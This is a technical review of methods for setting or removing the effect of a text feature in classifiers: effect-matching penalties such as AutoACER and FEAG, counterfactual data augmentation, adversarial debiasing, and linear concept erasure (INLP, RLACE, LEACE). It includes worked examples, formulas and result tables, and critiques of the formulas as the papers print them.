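### Effects that vary between texts

AutoACER's penalty squares the gap for each text before averaging, and the natural reading of FEAG's formula is the same. If d is the difference for a single text, the average penalty is

E[(d − τ)²] = (E[d] − τ)² + Var(d)

The difference d − τ equals (d − E[d]) + (E[d] − τ). When this sum is squared and averaged over texts, the cross term disappears because d − E[d] averages to zero. The two remaining terms are (E[d] − τ)², which penalises missing the target on average, and the variance of d, which penalises any variation between texts.

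For example, suppose a word should raise the probability by 0.3 in half of all texts and lower it by 0.1 in the other half. The average effect is 0.1, so the practitioner sets τ = 0.1. A classifier that responds correctly differs from this target by 0.2 in every text, so its penalty is 0.04, all of it due to variation in the effect across texts. A classifier that adds 0.3 in every text has the same penalty, although its average effect is three times too large.

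The penalty can even be lower for a wrong classifier than for a correct one. In the earlier example of "8/10", a score should add 0.10 in a plainly worded review and 0.90 in an ambiguous one, for an average of 0.50. A correct classifier has a penalty of 0.16, and one that adds 0.50 everywhere has a penalty of zero. At R = 100, training would sacrifice almost any amount of accuracy to make the effect uniform, because the difference in penalty becomes 16, while a classifier that always predicts 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69.

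Large targets cause a further problem. Bansal and Sharma estimated the effect of a high score in their IMDB data at about 0.53. If a classifier matched that on every review, f(X, 1) would equal f(X, 0) + 0.53. Since a probability can't exceed 1, f(X, 0) could be at most 0.47, and f(X, 1) would have to be at least 0.53. The classifier would then call every review with a high score positive and every other review negative, regardless of the rest of the text. It would classify 90% of the reviews correctly but get every minority review wrong. Any target above 0.5 has this consequence when the penalty is strong enough. With a target of 0.1, the word changes the predicted label only for texts that would score between 0.4 and 0.5 without it, so matching the effect text by text does much less harm.

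An alternative is to average first and square afterwards:

(mean of d over the batch − τ)²

A batch is the group of texts that the network processes before each update. For random batches of B texts, the expected penalty on the batch average is (E[d] − τ)² + Var(d)/B. Bansal and Sharma use batches of 32. With that size, the classifier with effects of +0.3 and −0.1 would have an expected penalty of 0.00125, instead of the 0.04 it gets when the penalty is applied to single texts. The gradient of the penalty on single texts pushes the 0.3 down and the −0.1 up. The gradient of the penalty on the batch average is zero if the average equals τ, and otherwise pushes both effects in the same direction.

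A penalty on the batch average also allows variation that makes no sense. Effects of +0.6 and −0.4 can also average 0.1 across a batch, and only the classification loss would discourage them. A feature that should never matter, such as dialect, therefore needs the penalty on single texts, while the batch average suits a feature whose influence should depend on context. If contexts have different targets, the penalty can use a separate average for each, but batches must then be large enough to contain several texts from every context. Neither FEAG nor AutoACER tests a batch-average penalty.

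### The order of the subtraction

The target τ refers to switching the feature on. For a text that has the feature, AutoACER's difference f(Z) − f(Z′) is f(X, 1) − f(X, 0), or d. For a text that lacks it, the original and the counterfactual change places, and the difference is −d. But the formula subtracts the same τ in both cases. If a share q of the texts has the feature and the classifier's effect is the same for all of them, the average penalty is

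q(d − τ)² + (1 − q)(−d − τ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = (2q − 1)τ

The penalty therefore reaches its minimum at the intended effect only if every text has the feature. With q = 0.9, the classifier learns 80% of the effect. With q = 0.5, the expression simplifies to d² + τ². Because τ² is constant, the penalty then trains the classifier as if the target were zero. With q = 0.2, the penalty is lowest at a learned effect of −0.6τ, which has the wrong sign.

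A network that can guess from the rest of the text whether the feature is likely would learn a different effect for each kind of text. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, "kill" appeared in 80% of the violent ones and 5% of the calm ones, and its effect was 0.10. Applying the same formula to each kind separately gives a best effect of +0.06 for violent comments and −0.09 for calm ones, so adding "kill" to a calm comment would lower its toxicity score.

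The fix is to put the version with the feature first, as FEAG does, or to reverse the sign of the difference for texts that lack the feature. Kumar and colleagues print the same formula in their preprint and the conference version and don't discuss the order. They may have trained with the correct signs, but this is hard to check because their code doesn't appear to be public. However, one of their experiments gave the result expected from the printed formula.

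### Training towards a wrong target

To test how much errors in the estimates matter, Kumar and colleagues trained with wrong targets. They chose attributes whose true effect was known or expected to be zero, set the penalty's target to a range of nonzero values, and repeated this for several penalty strengths and levels of correlation. The attributes were film genre in the synthetic sentences (with the words of praise and criticism hidden), the rotation of handwritten digits, and dialect in tweets.

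Changing the target made almost no difference. On the synthetic sentences with κ = 0.99 and R = 10, average group accuracy hardly changed across the whole range and stayed above that of standard training. ΔProb remained close to zero even with a target of 1, which Kumar and colleagues describe as "some form of self-correction". Results on the digits were similar. On tweets, accuracy was nearly constant, and ΔProb was below that of standard training at every level of correlation.

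A penalty that matches effects should not ignore a target of 1, although robustness to small errors would be welcome. We can work out what the penalty should do from the label probabilities behind the synthetic sentences. With the praise and criticism hidden, a classifier can use the fruit or flowers, which affect the label, or the genre, which doesn't. The table compares the best classifier that uses only the fruit or flowers with one that uses only the genre and predicts 0.95 for one group of genres and 0.05 for the other. The target for the genre is 1, and R is 10.

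| Classifier | Learned effect of genre | Classification loss | Total loss, correct signs | Total loss, formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit or flowers only | 0 | 0.65 | 10.65 | 10.65 |
| Genre only | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 18.63 |

With the correct signs, the classifier that relies on the genre has by far the lower loss, and ΔProb should end up close to 1. The printed formula instead gives a much lower loss to the classifier that ignores the genre. Praise and criticism are equally common in these sentences, as are the two groups of genres, so q is exactly 0.5. The printed formula then trains the classifier the same way for every target, which would produce the flat curves that Kumar and colleagues found. The two rotations in the digit data are also equally common, but the paper doesn't give the share of each dialect among the tweets.

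The classifier's accuracy is some evidence against this explanation. AutoACER is supposed to penalise every attribute, and fruit and flowers are equally common as well. If the printed formula had pushed their effect to zero too, the classifier would have had nothing left to predict from, yet it was more accurate than those trained with the other methods. Either Kumar and colleagues penalised only the genre in this experiment, or a weak penalty left the other attribute some influence, or their code had the correct signs and something else kept ΔProb low.

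One candidate is the way they chose which models to report. In these tests they did not use overall accuracy but the score

[majority accuracy + minority accuracy + (1 − ΔProb)] / 2

The score counts a reduction of 0.10 in ΔProb as much as a gain of 0.10 in minority accuracy, so it would tend to pick one of the 20 epochs at which the classifier happened not to use the genre much. It also uses the fact that the right effect is zero, which the wrong target was meant to withhold. But selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Kumar and colleagues chose models by overall accuracy, AutoACER still had the lowest ΔProb of all the methods on these sentences, even at κ = 0.99, where its target for the genre was 0.7.

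They also report that the classifiers perform equally well whichever estimator supplies the target. This is a weak test, because on the synthetic sentences at κ = 0.99 the four versions of the estimate lie between 0.65 and 0.70, and all of them become 0.7 when rounded.

An experiment with unequal shares would settle this. If 80% of the sentences had the feature and the target were 1, a strong penalty with the correct signs should produce a learned effect near 1, and the printed formula should produce 0.6. A result near zero would show real self-correction. Until someone runs this experiment, the existing results are good evidence that AutoACER can remove an attribute's influence, but not that it can preserve the right amount when the attribute matters.

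### Whether the ranking of effects is enough

Kumar and colleagues suggest a different reason for the robustness, based on a theorem. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, the method chooses the right classifier as long as the estimates rank genuine attributes above spurious ones.

The theorem concerns a simpler model than the ones in most of their experiments. The encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, is frozen. The list divides cleanly into blocks, one for each attribute, and a linear classifier gives each block its own set of weights. The classification loss rewards a large margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. The penalty is also a different one:

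R Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / |τ̂ⱼ|

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the vector of weights for attribute j and τ̂ⱼ is its estimated effect. The smaller the estimated effect, the more each unit of weight costs. Nothing in this penalty asks a learned effect to equal its estimate.

The simplest case has one genuine and one spurious attribute, and fixes the total length of the weights at 1. If the genuine attribute gets weight θ, the spurious one gets √(1 − θ²). With estimated effects of 0.30 for the genuine attribute and 0.10 for the spurious one, a classifier with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 has a penalty of 0.8/0.30 + 0.6/0.10 = 8.67, before multiplication by R. A classifier that uses only the genuine attribute has a penalty of 1/0.30 = 3.33. No mixture can have a lower penalty than the genuine attribute alone, because θ + √(1 − θ²) is never less than 1 and weight on the spurious attribute is penalised more heavily.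 If R is large enough, this difference in penalty outweighs any gain in margin from using both attributes. The result also holds for estimates as close as 0.9 and 0.8.

Correct ranking is not always sufficient when there are more attributes. With K genuine attributes and J spurious ones, a sufficient condition is that for every pair

|τ̂ₛ| × (K/J) × η < |τ̂_g|

where s is the spurious attribute and g the genuine one. To find η, take the extra weight that g gets when the classifier may use only genuine attributes, and divide it by the weight that s gets when the classifier may use everything. (The remark after the theorem has the factor (K/J)η on the wrong side, but the proof has it right.) With three genuine attributes, one spurious attribute and η = 0.8, the spurious estimate has to be less than 42% of each genuine one. The conference version of the theorem needs the condition to hold only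 on average over the pairs.

The theorem can't explain the experiment with wrong targets. No effect is larger than 1, so an attribute with a target of 1 can never rank below a genuine one. The ordinary estimates also break the condition when the correlation is strong. The true effect of the fruit or flowers is 0.29, and its Riesz estimates stay between 0.29 and 0.32 at every level of correlation. The estimate for the genre is 0.31 at κ = 0.7, slightly above the 0.30 for the fruit or flowers, and it reaches 0.70 at κ = 0.99. The theorem's penalty would then be 1/0.29 = 3.4 for using the fruit or flowers alone and 1/0.70 = 1.4 for using the genre alone, so a large R would favour the wrong attribute.

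The assumption about separate blocks is also strong for text. Kumar and colleagues train BERT along with the classifier on tweets and comments, and nothing keeps the information about dialect apart from the information about sentiment. The theorem may be useful for classifiers built on a frozen representation with a separate block for each attribute. It offers little assurance that a wrong estimate is harmless with the penalty AutoACER actually uses.

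### Penalties on slopes and word weights

For numerical inputs, the penalty of Kancheti and colleagues compares the slope of the network's output with the slope of a curve drawn by an expert. The slope can vary from point to point, so the target doesn't have to be a single average. The equivalent for text would be a target that depends on the rest of the review, which is much harder for an expert to specify.

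Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, do without estimated effects altogether. They train a logistic regression and penalise its word weights at different rates. The loss is

L + λ_C × (mean squared weight of genuine words) + λ_S × (mean squared weight of spurious words) + λ_O × (mean squared weight of all other words)

Two students marked the genuine and spurious words by hand. As in the theorem above, the penalty falls more heavily on some weights than others but does not train the model to match a particular effect. In the paper's opening example, the weight of "Spielberg" falls from 0.712 to 0.290, and that of "interesting" rises from 0.576 to 0.874.

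They tested the classifiers on ordinary reviews and on copies that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, edited | Kindle, ordinary | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty on every word | 84.5 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
| Spurious words removed | 83.5 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 51.0 |
| Penalty on spurious words only | 83.8 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 |
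| Penalty on all words not marked genuine | 84.3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 64.1 |

Penalising the spurious words worked about as well as removing them on IMDB and slightly better on Kindle. Penalising every word that the students had not marked as genuine helped more. Much of the unwanted influence was apparently spread across ordinary words that nobody would have listed as spurious, so a method that corrects only a few chosen words would miss it. The edited reviews may overstate this influence, however, because they keep nearly all of the original wording, and any dependence on that wording lowers a classifier's score.

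Logistic regression also allows for variation between texts, which the penalty on single probabilities doesn't. Each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the resulting change in probability depends on the rest of the text. A weight of 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises one of 0.05 only to 0.28. This is closer to how "8/10" should work, with a larger effect in an ambiguous review than in a plainly negative one. A practitioner could get similar behaviour from BERT by training it towards a constant difference in log-odds, chosen so that the average change in probability equals τ.

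Wang and colleagues also compared their penalties with training on counterfactual reviews. This training raised accuracy on the edited reviews to 86.9% for IMDB and 72.0% for Kindle, well above the accuracy achieved with any of the penalties, but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 81.8% and 75.2%.

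## Changing the training data instead of the loss

Training on counterfactual reviews changes the data but not the loss function. FEAG's published results also come from changing the data, not from its penalty. Bansal and Sharma copy each training text with the feature switched, label the copy, and train the classifier on the originals and copies together.

### Flipping labels at a chosen rate

No one has labelled the copies, so FEAG estimates their labels. It starts with the original's label and flips it in some cases, at a rate that moves the average label by τ.

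Suppose 30% of the texts without a word are positive and τ = 0.1. Then 40% of the copies with the word added should be positive. FEAG keeps the positive labels and changes a random share of the negative ones to positive. Negatives make up 70% of the texts, so the share is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. In 1,000 texts, 100 of the 700 negatives change and positives rise from 300 to 400.

For texts that already contain the word, the copy lacks it and the flips go the other way. If 80% of these texts are positive, 70% of the copies should be. FEAG keeps the negative labels and flips 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, of the positive ones. The two rates are

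adding the word: flip τ / P(Y = 0 | T = 0) of the negatives

removing the word: flip τ / P(Y = 1 | T = 1) of the positives

If τ is negative, one first swaps the coding of T.

The paper prints the first denominator in both cases. This hardly matters in the IMDB data, where both denominators are probably close to 0.9, but it matters more when one label is rare. If 95% of the texts without a word are negative and 40% of the texts with it are positive, the printed rate for removal is 0.1/0.95, or 10.5%. Flipping 10.5% of the positives lowers their share by 4 points instead of 10. The error may be a misprint, but anyone who reuses the paper's code should check that line.

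The resulting labels are right on average, but FEAG chooses which ones to flip without regard to the rest of the text. In the IMDB data, with an effect of about 0.53, it flips about 59% of the negative reviews when it adds a high score. A negative review that calls the film unwatchable is as likely to be flipped as one that could be read either way. Plainly negative reviews therefore change the most as a group, because more of them have a negative label to flip, whereas a real score should change ambiguous reviews more. Among reviews of which 5% were positive, the positive share rises by 56 points, to 61%. Among reviews of which half were positive, it rises by 29 points, to 79%.

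In the first example, a practitioner could easily remove part of the randomness by giving every negative copy a label of 0.143 instead of flipping one in seven. The expected loss is the same, and a large network then has no arbitrary labels to memorise. The new labels would still not depend on context.

### How much the copies count

FEAG adds up two average losses:

(loss on the originals) + λ × (loss on the copies)

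Bansal and Sharma set λ to 0.1, so each copy counts a tenth as much as an original. The earlier example of 1,000 comments shows what this weight does. "Kill" appears in 200 of them. Its true effect on toxicity is 0.10, but 68% of the comments with the word are toxic, compared with 13% of the others. The next table shows the gap between these two percentages after the copies are added.

| Weight of the copies | Gap with τ = 0.10 | Gap with τ = 0 |
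|---|---|---|
| 0 (originals only) | 55 points | 55 points |
| 0.1 | 41 points | 38 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 0 points |

When copies count as much as originals, the gap equals the target exactly, because every text appears both with and without the word. At a copy weight of 0.1, most of the original correlation remains, and lowering the target from 0.10 to zero makes a difference of only 3 points.

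The gain can be larger than these figures for a classifier that reads the whole comment. The data contain only 40 calm comments with "kill". FEAG adds 760 more by inserting the word into the other calm comments. Each copy has a tenth of the weight of an original comment, so together they count as 76. The copies therefore supply about two-thirds of the training weight for calm comments with "kill".

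Raising λ would weaken the correlation further, but it would also give the arbitrary labels more influence. If the IMDB training set is roughly symmetrical, it has about 610 negative reviews without a high score and 68 with one. Adding a high score to the 610 produces about 360 copies labelled positive and 250 labelled negative. At full weight, negative prose with a high score would have more positive labels than negative ones, 360 to 318, and the classifier would learn to misclassify the minority reviews. At a weight of 0.1, the negative labels outweigh the positive ones by about 93 to 36. A low weight is therefore sensible for "8/10", but "kill" has a smaller effect and could probably use a higher one. Bansal and Sharma report results only for 0.1.

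The gradients suggest why they found this version easier to optimise. In the earlier example of a comment with a prediction of 0.999 and a copy with 0.001, the penalty hardly moved either score. If FEAG labels that copy toxic, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to its logit has a magnitude of almost 1 and raises the score. Weighting reduces the gradient to about 0.1, which is still about 50 times the penalty's gradient at strength 1.

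### Who supplies the label

FEAG edits a text first and then works out its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started with the label instead. They asked crowd workers to edit film reviews to fit the opposite label, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each of the 1,707 training reviews has a counterpart with the other label. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it. The whole project, which also included a similar set of sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

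Words that the workers left alone, such as "romantic" and "horror", now appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer predict either one. Nobody has to list these words. BERT trained on originals and revisions together was more accurate on other kinds of text than BERT trained on the same number of ordinary reviews: 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp. On ordinary IMDB reviews it was slightly less accurate, at 88.5% against 90.2%.

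The method does much less for a feature like "8/10". The workers often changed the rating along with the prose. In one review, they changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Because both change together, the pair doesn't show how much either contributes, and the rating still agrees with the label in both versions. If a classifier already gives ratings too much weight, pairs like this won't correct it.

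*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) replaces the workers with a program. The program finds words that decide the label by looking for pairs of sentences that are nearly identical except for one word and have opposite labels, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". It then replaces all such words in a text with antonyms and reverses the label. For example, it turns the negative Kindle review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive one in which the book sounded interesting. "Free" appears in both versions, and its weight in a logistic regression shrank from −1.41 to −0.92.

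The program found 32 words for IMDB, and the authors judged that 27 of them did determine the label. Training on its output raised accuracy on human-edited IMDB reviews from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered it on ordinary ones from 81.6% to 74.2%. When people picked the words instead, 282 in all, accuracy was 85.7% on edited reviews and 77.3% on ordinary ones. Training on the workers' revisions gave slightly higher accuracy than this on edited reviews and clearly higher accuracy on ordinary ones. A list of about 100 words gave most of the benefit on edited reviews and takes far less work to write than 1,707 revised reviews.

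Another approach switches a feature but always keeps the label, as when a program changes a tweet's dialect but not its sentiment label. Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edits that keep the label stop a model from being too sensitive to a change, while edits that flip it stop a model from being too insensitive. FEAG always keeps the label when its target is zero, but with any other target it keeps some labels and flips others.

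| Kind of copy | Label of the copy | Main cost | Effect it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | The opposite one, given in advance | About $0.65 and five minutes per review | 1 for the edited passages together, 0 for everything else |
| Antonyms swapped by a program | Always the opposite one | A word list, or none | 1 for the swapped words together, 0 for everything else |
| Feature switched, label kept | Always the original one | A way of switching the feature | 0 for the feature |
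| FEAG | The original one, flipped at a set rate | A way of switching the feature and an estimate of its effect | τ for the feature |

Of these methods, only FEAG can represent a small effect. It is also the only one whose labels nobody can check by reading the text, because a flipped label is often wrong for that particular text.

### Why edited data helps less than hoped

Human editors change only some of the features that determine the label. In an example from Joshi and He, two children are eating a pizza, so the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true. An editor who wants a contradiction changes "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears in both a true sentence and a false one, so a classifier trained on the pair learns that the number is irrelevant. It may then miss the contradiction when another editor writes "three children".

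Joshi and He prove that this can make augmentation worse than no augmentation. They use a linear model in which genuine and spurious features are equally strong, and test it on data where the spurious ones no longer predict the label. If the features the editors changed carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, the augmented model has a larger error than the model trained without augmentation.

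They found a similar pattern with RoBERTa on edited pairs from SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI. They trained it on 1,400 examples, half of them edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Mixing more types of edit, while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, improved accuracy on MNLI.

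More edited data did not solve the problem. On MNLI, training on edited SNLI pairs beat training on ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored about the same with edited data (60.2%) as without it (59.7%), while the stronger RoBERTa scored lower with it (70.0%) than without it (73.8%). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had reached much the same conclusion, and added that if an edit takes as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data. The gains on film reviews were clearer, so the task seems to matter.

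Editors also introduce new correlations. A person turning a true sentence into a contradiction will often add "not". Sentences with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited SNLI data than in the ordinary data. Models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the ordinary data.

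FEAG avoids this last problem because it applies the same rule-based edit to every text, but it has a milder form of the first. When FEAG keeps a label, the rest of the text predicts it as well as before, but each flipped label teaches the classifier to associate the rest of the text with the opposite label. This affected one negative in seven with τ = 0.1, and it affects more than half of the negatives for the IMDB scores.

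Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) report hate speech results in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* that bear more directly on matching an effect. They trained BERT to detect sexism and hate speech, with and without human-edited posts in the training data, and tested it on tweets that mention women, ethnic groups and other identities. The F1 score, here averaged over both classes, combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

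| Task and test set | F1, original data | F1, with edits | Harmless posts flagged, original data | Harmless posts flagged, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57 | 0.65 | 16% | 37% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60 | 0.65 | 36% | 43% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 | 0.53 | 32% | 49% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 | 0.88 | 24% | 8% |

HateCheck is a set of test sentences written to expose the mistakes of such classifiers. Training on the edits improved F1 in all four tests, but in three of them the classifier also flagged more harmless posts. Sen and colleagues attribute this to edits of the identity words themselves. If an editor makes a sexist post acceptable by changing the word for women, the classifier learns that the word made the post sexist. False alarms on HateCheck were worst when all the edits in the training data were of this kind. Mixing in other edits, such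 as inserting a negation, reduced the false alarms for hate speech without lowering F1. The kind of edit may also explain the exception in the last row, because many of the hate speech edits changed the emotional words, and the classifier got better at recognising sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless.

An edit that always flips the label implies an effect of 1 for a word whose average effect is probably small. FEAG's rule would keep most labels when switching such a word, so it should cause fewer false alarms. Nobody seems to have tried it on this problem.

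### Copies written by language models

Much of the newer work uses a language model to rewrite the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) lets the model change more of a review than the minimum. Training on these looser rewrites beat two earlier automatic methods, including Wang and Culotta's, in nearly every test. It also beat training on human-written revisions on most data from other sources, though the human revisions remained better for classifying human-edited reviews. The extra variety probably helps for the reason Joshi and He give, since a freer rewrite changes more of the words that matter.

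*CoBA* (2025) changes the original text more. A language model breaks the text into short subject-relation-object statements, changes some of them to counter several biases at once, and writes a new text from the result. The paper reports gains both on data like the training data and on shifted data. Because so much changes at once, the new texts are of little use for measuring or setting the effect of one word.

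*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) is closer to FEAG because it starts from particular phrases. It picks the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one label in a dataset of sentence pairs, and has a language model write versions of the examples with a different label. Each phrase then occurs about equally often with two conflicting labels. This is suitable when the correlation is accidental, but for "not" or a film score it would also remove the causal part of the correlation, which FEAG was designed to keep.

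Language models have made the copies much easier to produce, but none of these three methods uses an estimated effect to decide the labels. A practitioner could now ask a language model to label each of FEAG's copies individually, taking the context into account. The effect of the feature would then come from the model's labels, including their biases, and the practitioner would need a sample of human labels to check them.

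### Augmentation against the penalty

Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data. For augmentation, they used a method by Mouli and Ribeiro, which first decides which attributes are spurious, then adds copies of the training examples with those attributes switched and the labels unchanged. The method correctly identified dialect as spurious in the tweets, and race, gender and religion as spurious in the comments, so the comparison on these datasets is mostly between augmentation and regularisation themselves.

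On the tweets, augmentation had the best average group accuracy of all the methods, while AutoACER's penalty did about as well as standard training. But the penalty had the lowest ΔProb, and by that measure augmentation depended on dialect even more than standard training did. On CivilComments the differences were smaller. Both methods had similar average group accuracy, somewhat higher than standard training. ΔProb was at most 0.10 for every method, and the penalty brought it close to zero.

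A classifier can train on both versions of every tweet, with the same label, and still respond to the switch, because cross-entropy is computed separately for each version. If a positive tweet gets 0.95 and its copy gets 0.70, both predictions are correct and neither adds much to the loss, yet they differ by 0.25. The penalty would act directly on that difference, but it would not penalise 0.40 for both versions, where ΔProb is zero and both predictions are wrong. The penalty also has an advantage when methods are compared by ΔProb, since it trains the classifier on almost exactly that quantity. Some of the remaining ΔProb may come from new wording rather than dialect, because a language model reworded whole tweets.

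When Kumar and colleagues combined the two methods, the classifier kept the gain in average group accuracy and had a lower ΔProb than with augmentation alone or standard training.

Kumar and colleagues then tested why accuracy had improved. Augmentation doubles the data, so the classifier also gets twice as many updates. When they discarded half of the original examples before making copies, which returned both the data and the updates to their usual number, the gain disappeared. In another control, they kept all the examples but trained on a random half of the augmented data in each pass, which halved only the updates. The gain remained, so extra updates are not the main cause. The classifier did not become less dependent on dialect either, so they say they don't know what the main cause is and leave the question to future work.

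The rewritten tweets may work as paraphrases, expressing the same sentiment in other words, which could help a sentiment classifier regardless of dialect. This fits the first control, where the copies roughly made up for the loss of half the originals. It also fits the difference between the datasets. Augmentation had no clear advantage over the penalty on the comments, which were edited by deleting listed words and so gained no new wording. Adding copies that reword each tweet within its own dialect would test this directly. If accuracy rose as much, the switch of dialect would not be the reason for the gain.

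The comparison also leaves out nonzero target effects, which FEAG was designed to handle. All the added copies kept their labels, which amounts to a target of zero. No experiment has yet compared FEAG's flipped labels with a penalty that has the same nonzero target, on a feature such as a film score that should keep some of its influence.

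## Comparison with adversarial debiasing and removal from the representation

FEAG and AutoACER both need a copy of each text with the feature switched. Such copies are hard to write when the feature is a dialect, and even harder when it is something like the writer's age. An older family of methods doesn't need them. These methods try to remove information that reveals the attribute from the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from a text just before its last layer makes a prediction.

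### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains three parts together. An encoder h turns the text into a representation, a task head c predicts the label from it, and an adversary a predicts the attribute T from the same representation. The encoder and the task head minimise the following quantity, while the adversary maximises it:

L(c(h(Z)), Y) − λ L(a(h(Z)), T)

The adversary affects only the second term, so it maximises the whole objective by minimising its own loss. The encoder has to produce a representation that helps predict the label but not the attribute.

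In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) found a simple way to train all three parts at once, by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. They worked on image recognition, and their "attribute" was which of two collections an image came from. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. For example, if the task loss has a gradient of 0.2 for one of the encoder's parameters, the adversary's loss has a gradient of 0.5, and λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Gradient descent then moves the parameter in the direction that increases the task loss.

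Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute has really been removed when the adversary predicts it no better than chance. They trained small networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's race (with dialect as a proxy), gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary, and chance accuracy was 50%.

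| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

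The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in all four cases, which gave a false impression of success. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task.

Adversarial training did even worse with BERT in a later test by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They trained BERT to predict professions from short biographies, with an adversary for gender. The adversary's accuracy ended close to chance, but a new classifier recovered gender with 99% accuracy, compared with 97% after ordinary training.

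### Removing directions from the representation

Projection methods leave the trained encoder alone and edit its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the attribute from the representation x. They then subtract the part of x that lies along w:

x − (w·x / w·w) w

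The result has no component along w, so this classifier can no longer tell the texts apart. Another classifier may still detect the attribute in what remains, so they train a new one on it and repeat the subtraction until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Finally, they retrain the task's last layer on the edited representations.

In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds of removal lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. This matters less if only a linear last layer will use the representation.

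INLP can remove more directions than necessary. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), the method of Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, sets the number of directions in advance and looks for the ones whose removal does most damage to the best linear predictor of the attribute:

min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(Tᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ)

θ is the predictor's list of weights, and P is a projection that deletes k directions. Projections are awkward to search with gradients, so the method also allows blends of projections during the search, and alternates between improving θ and improving P. On the biographies, with BERT frozen, removing one direction lowered linear accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the level of guessing. INLP needed about 100 directions for this, and accuracy on professions fell from 79.1% to 71.9%. With RLACE it fell only to 78.9%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat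 around the Bush* (2022) similarly found that one well-chosen projection protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other words' positions less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. With two values, there is only one difference between averages to remove. The method, least-squares concept erasure, does this with a formula and no training:

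r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the centred data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P extracts the part that varies with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling before the subtraction. This edit changes the representations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that makes the averages equal.

### Containing an attribute and responding to it

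Adversarial debiasing and removal methods limit how well the attribute can be predicted from the representation, whereas effect regularisation limits how much the output changes when the attribute changes. The argument for removal is that a network can't use information that has been completely removed from its representation. However, a representation can also contain information that doesn't affect the output.

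Suppose the representation consists of two numbers. The first, s, is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. The second, t, is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. The feature agrees with the label in 80% of texts. The last layer converts 2s into a probability and does not use t. The table shows the effect of applying LEACE without changing the last layer.

| Text | Share | Probability of "positive" before | s after LEACE | Probability of "positive" after |
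|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with feature | 40% | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Positive, without | 10% | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Negative, with feature | 10% | 0.12 | −1.6 | 0.04 |
| Negative, without | 40% | 0.12 | −0.4 | 0.31 |

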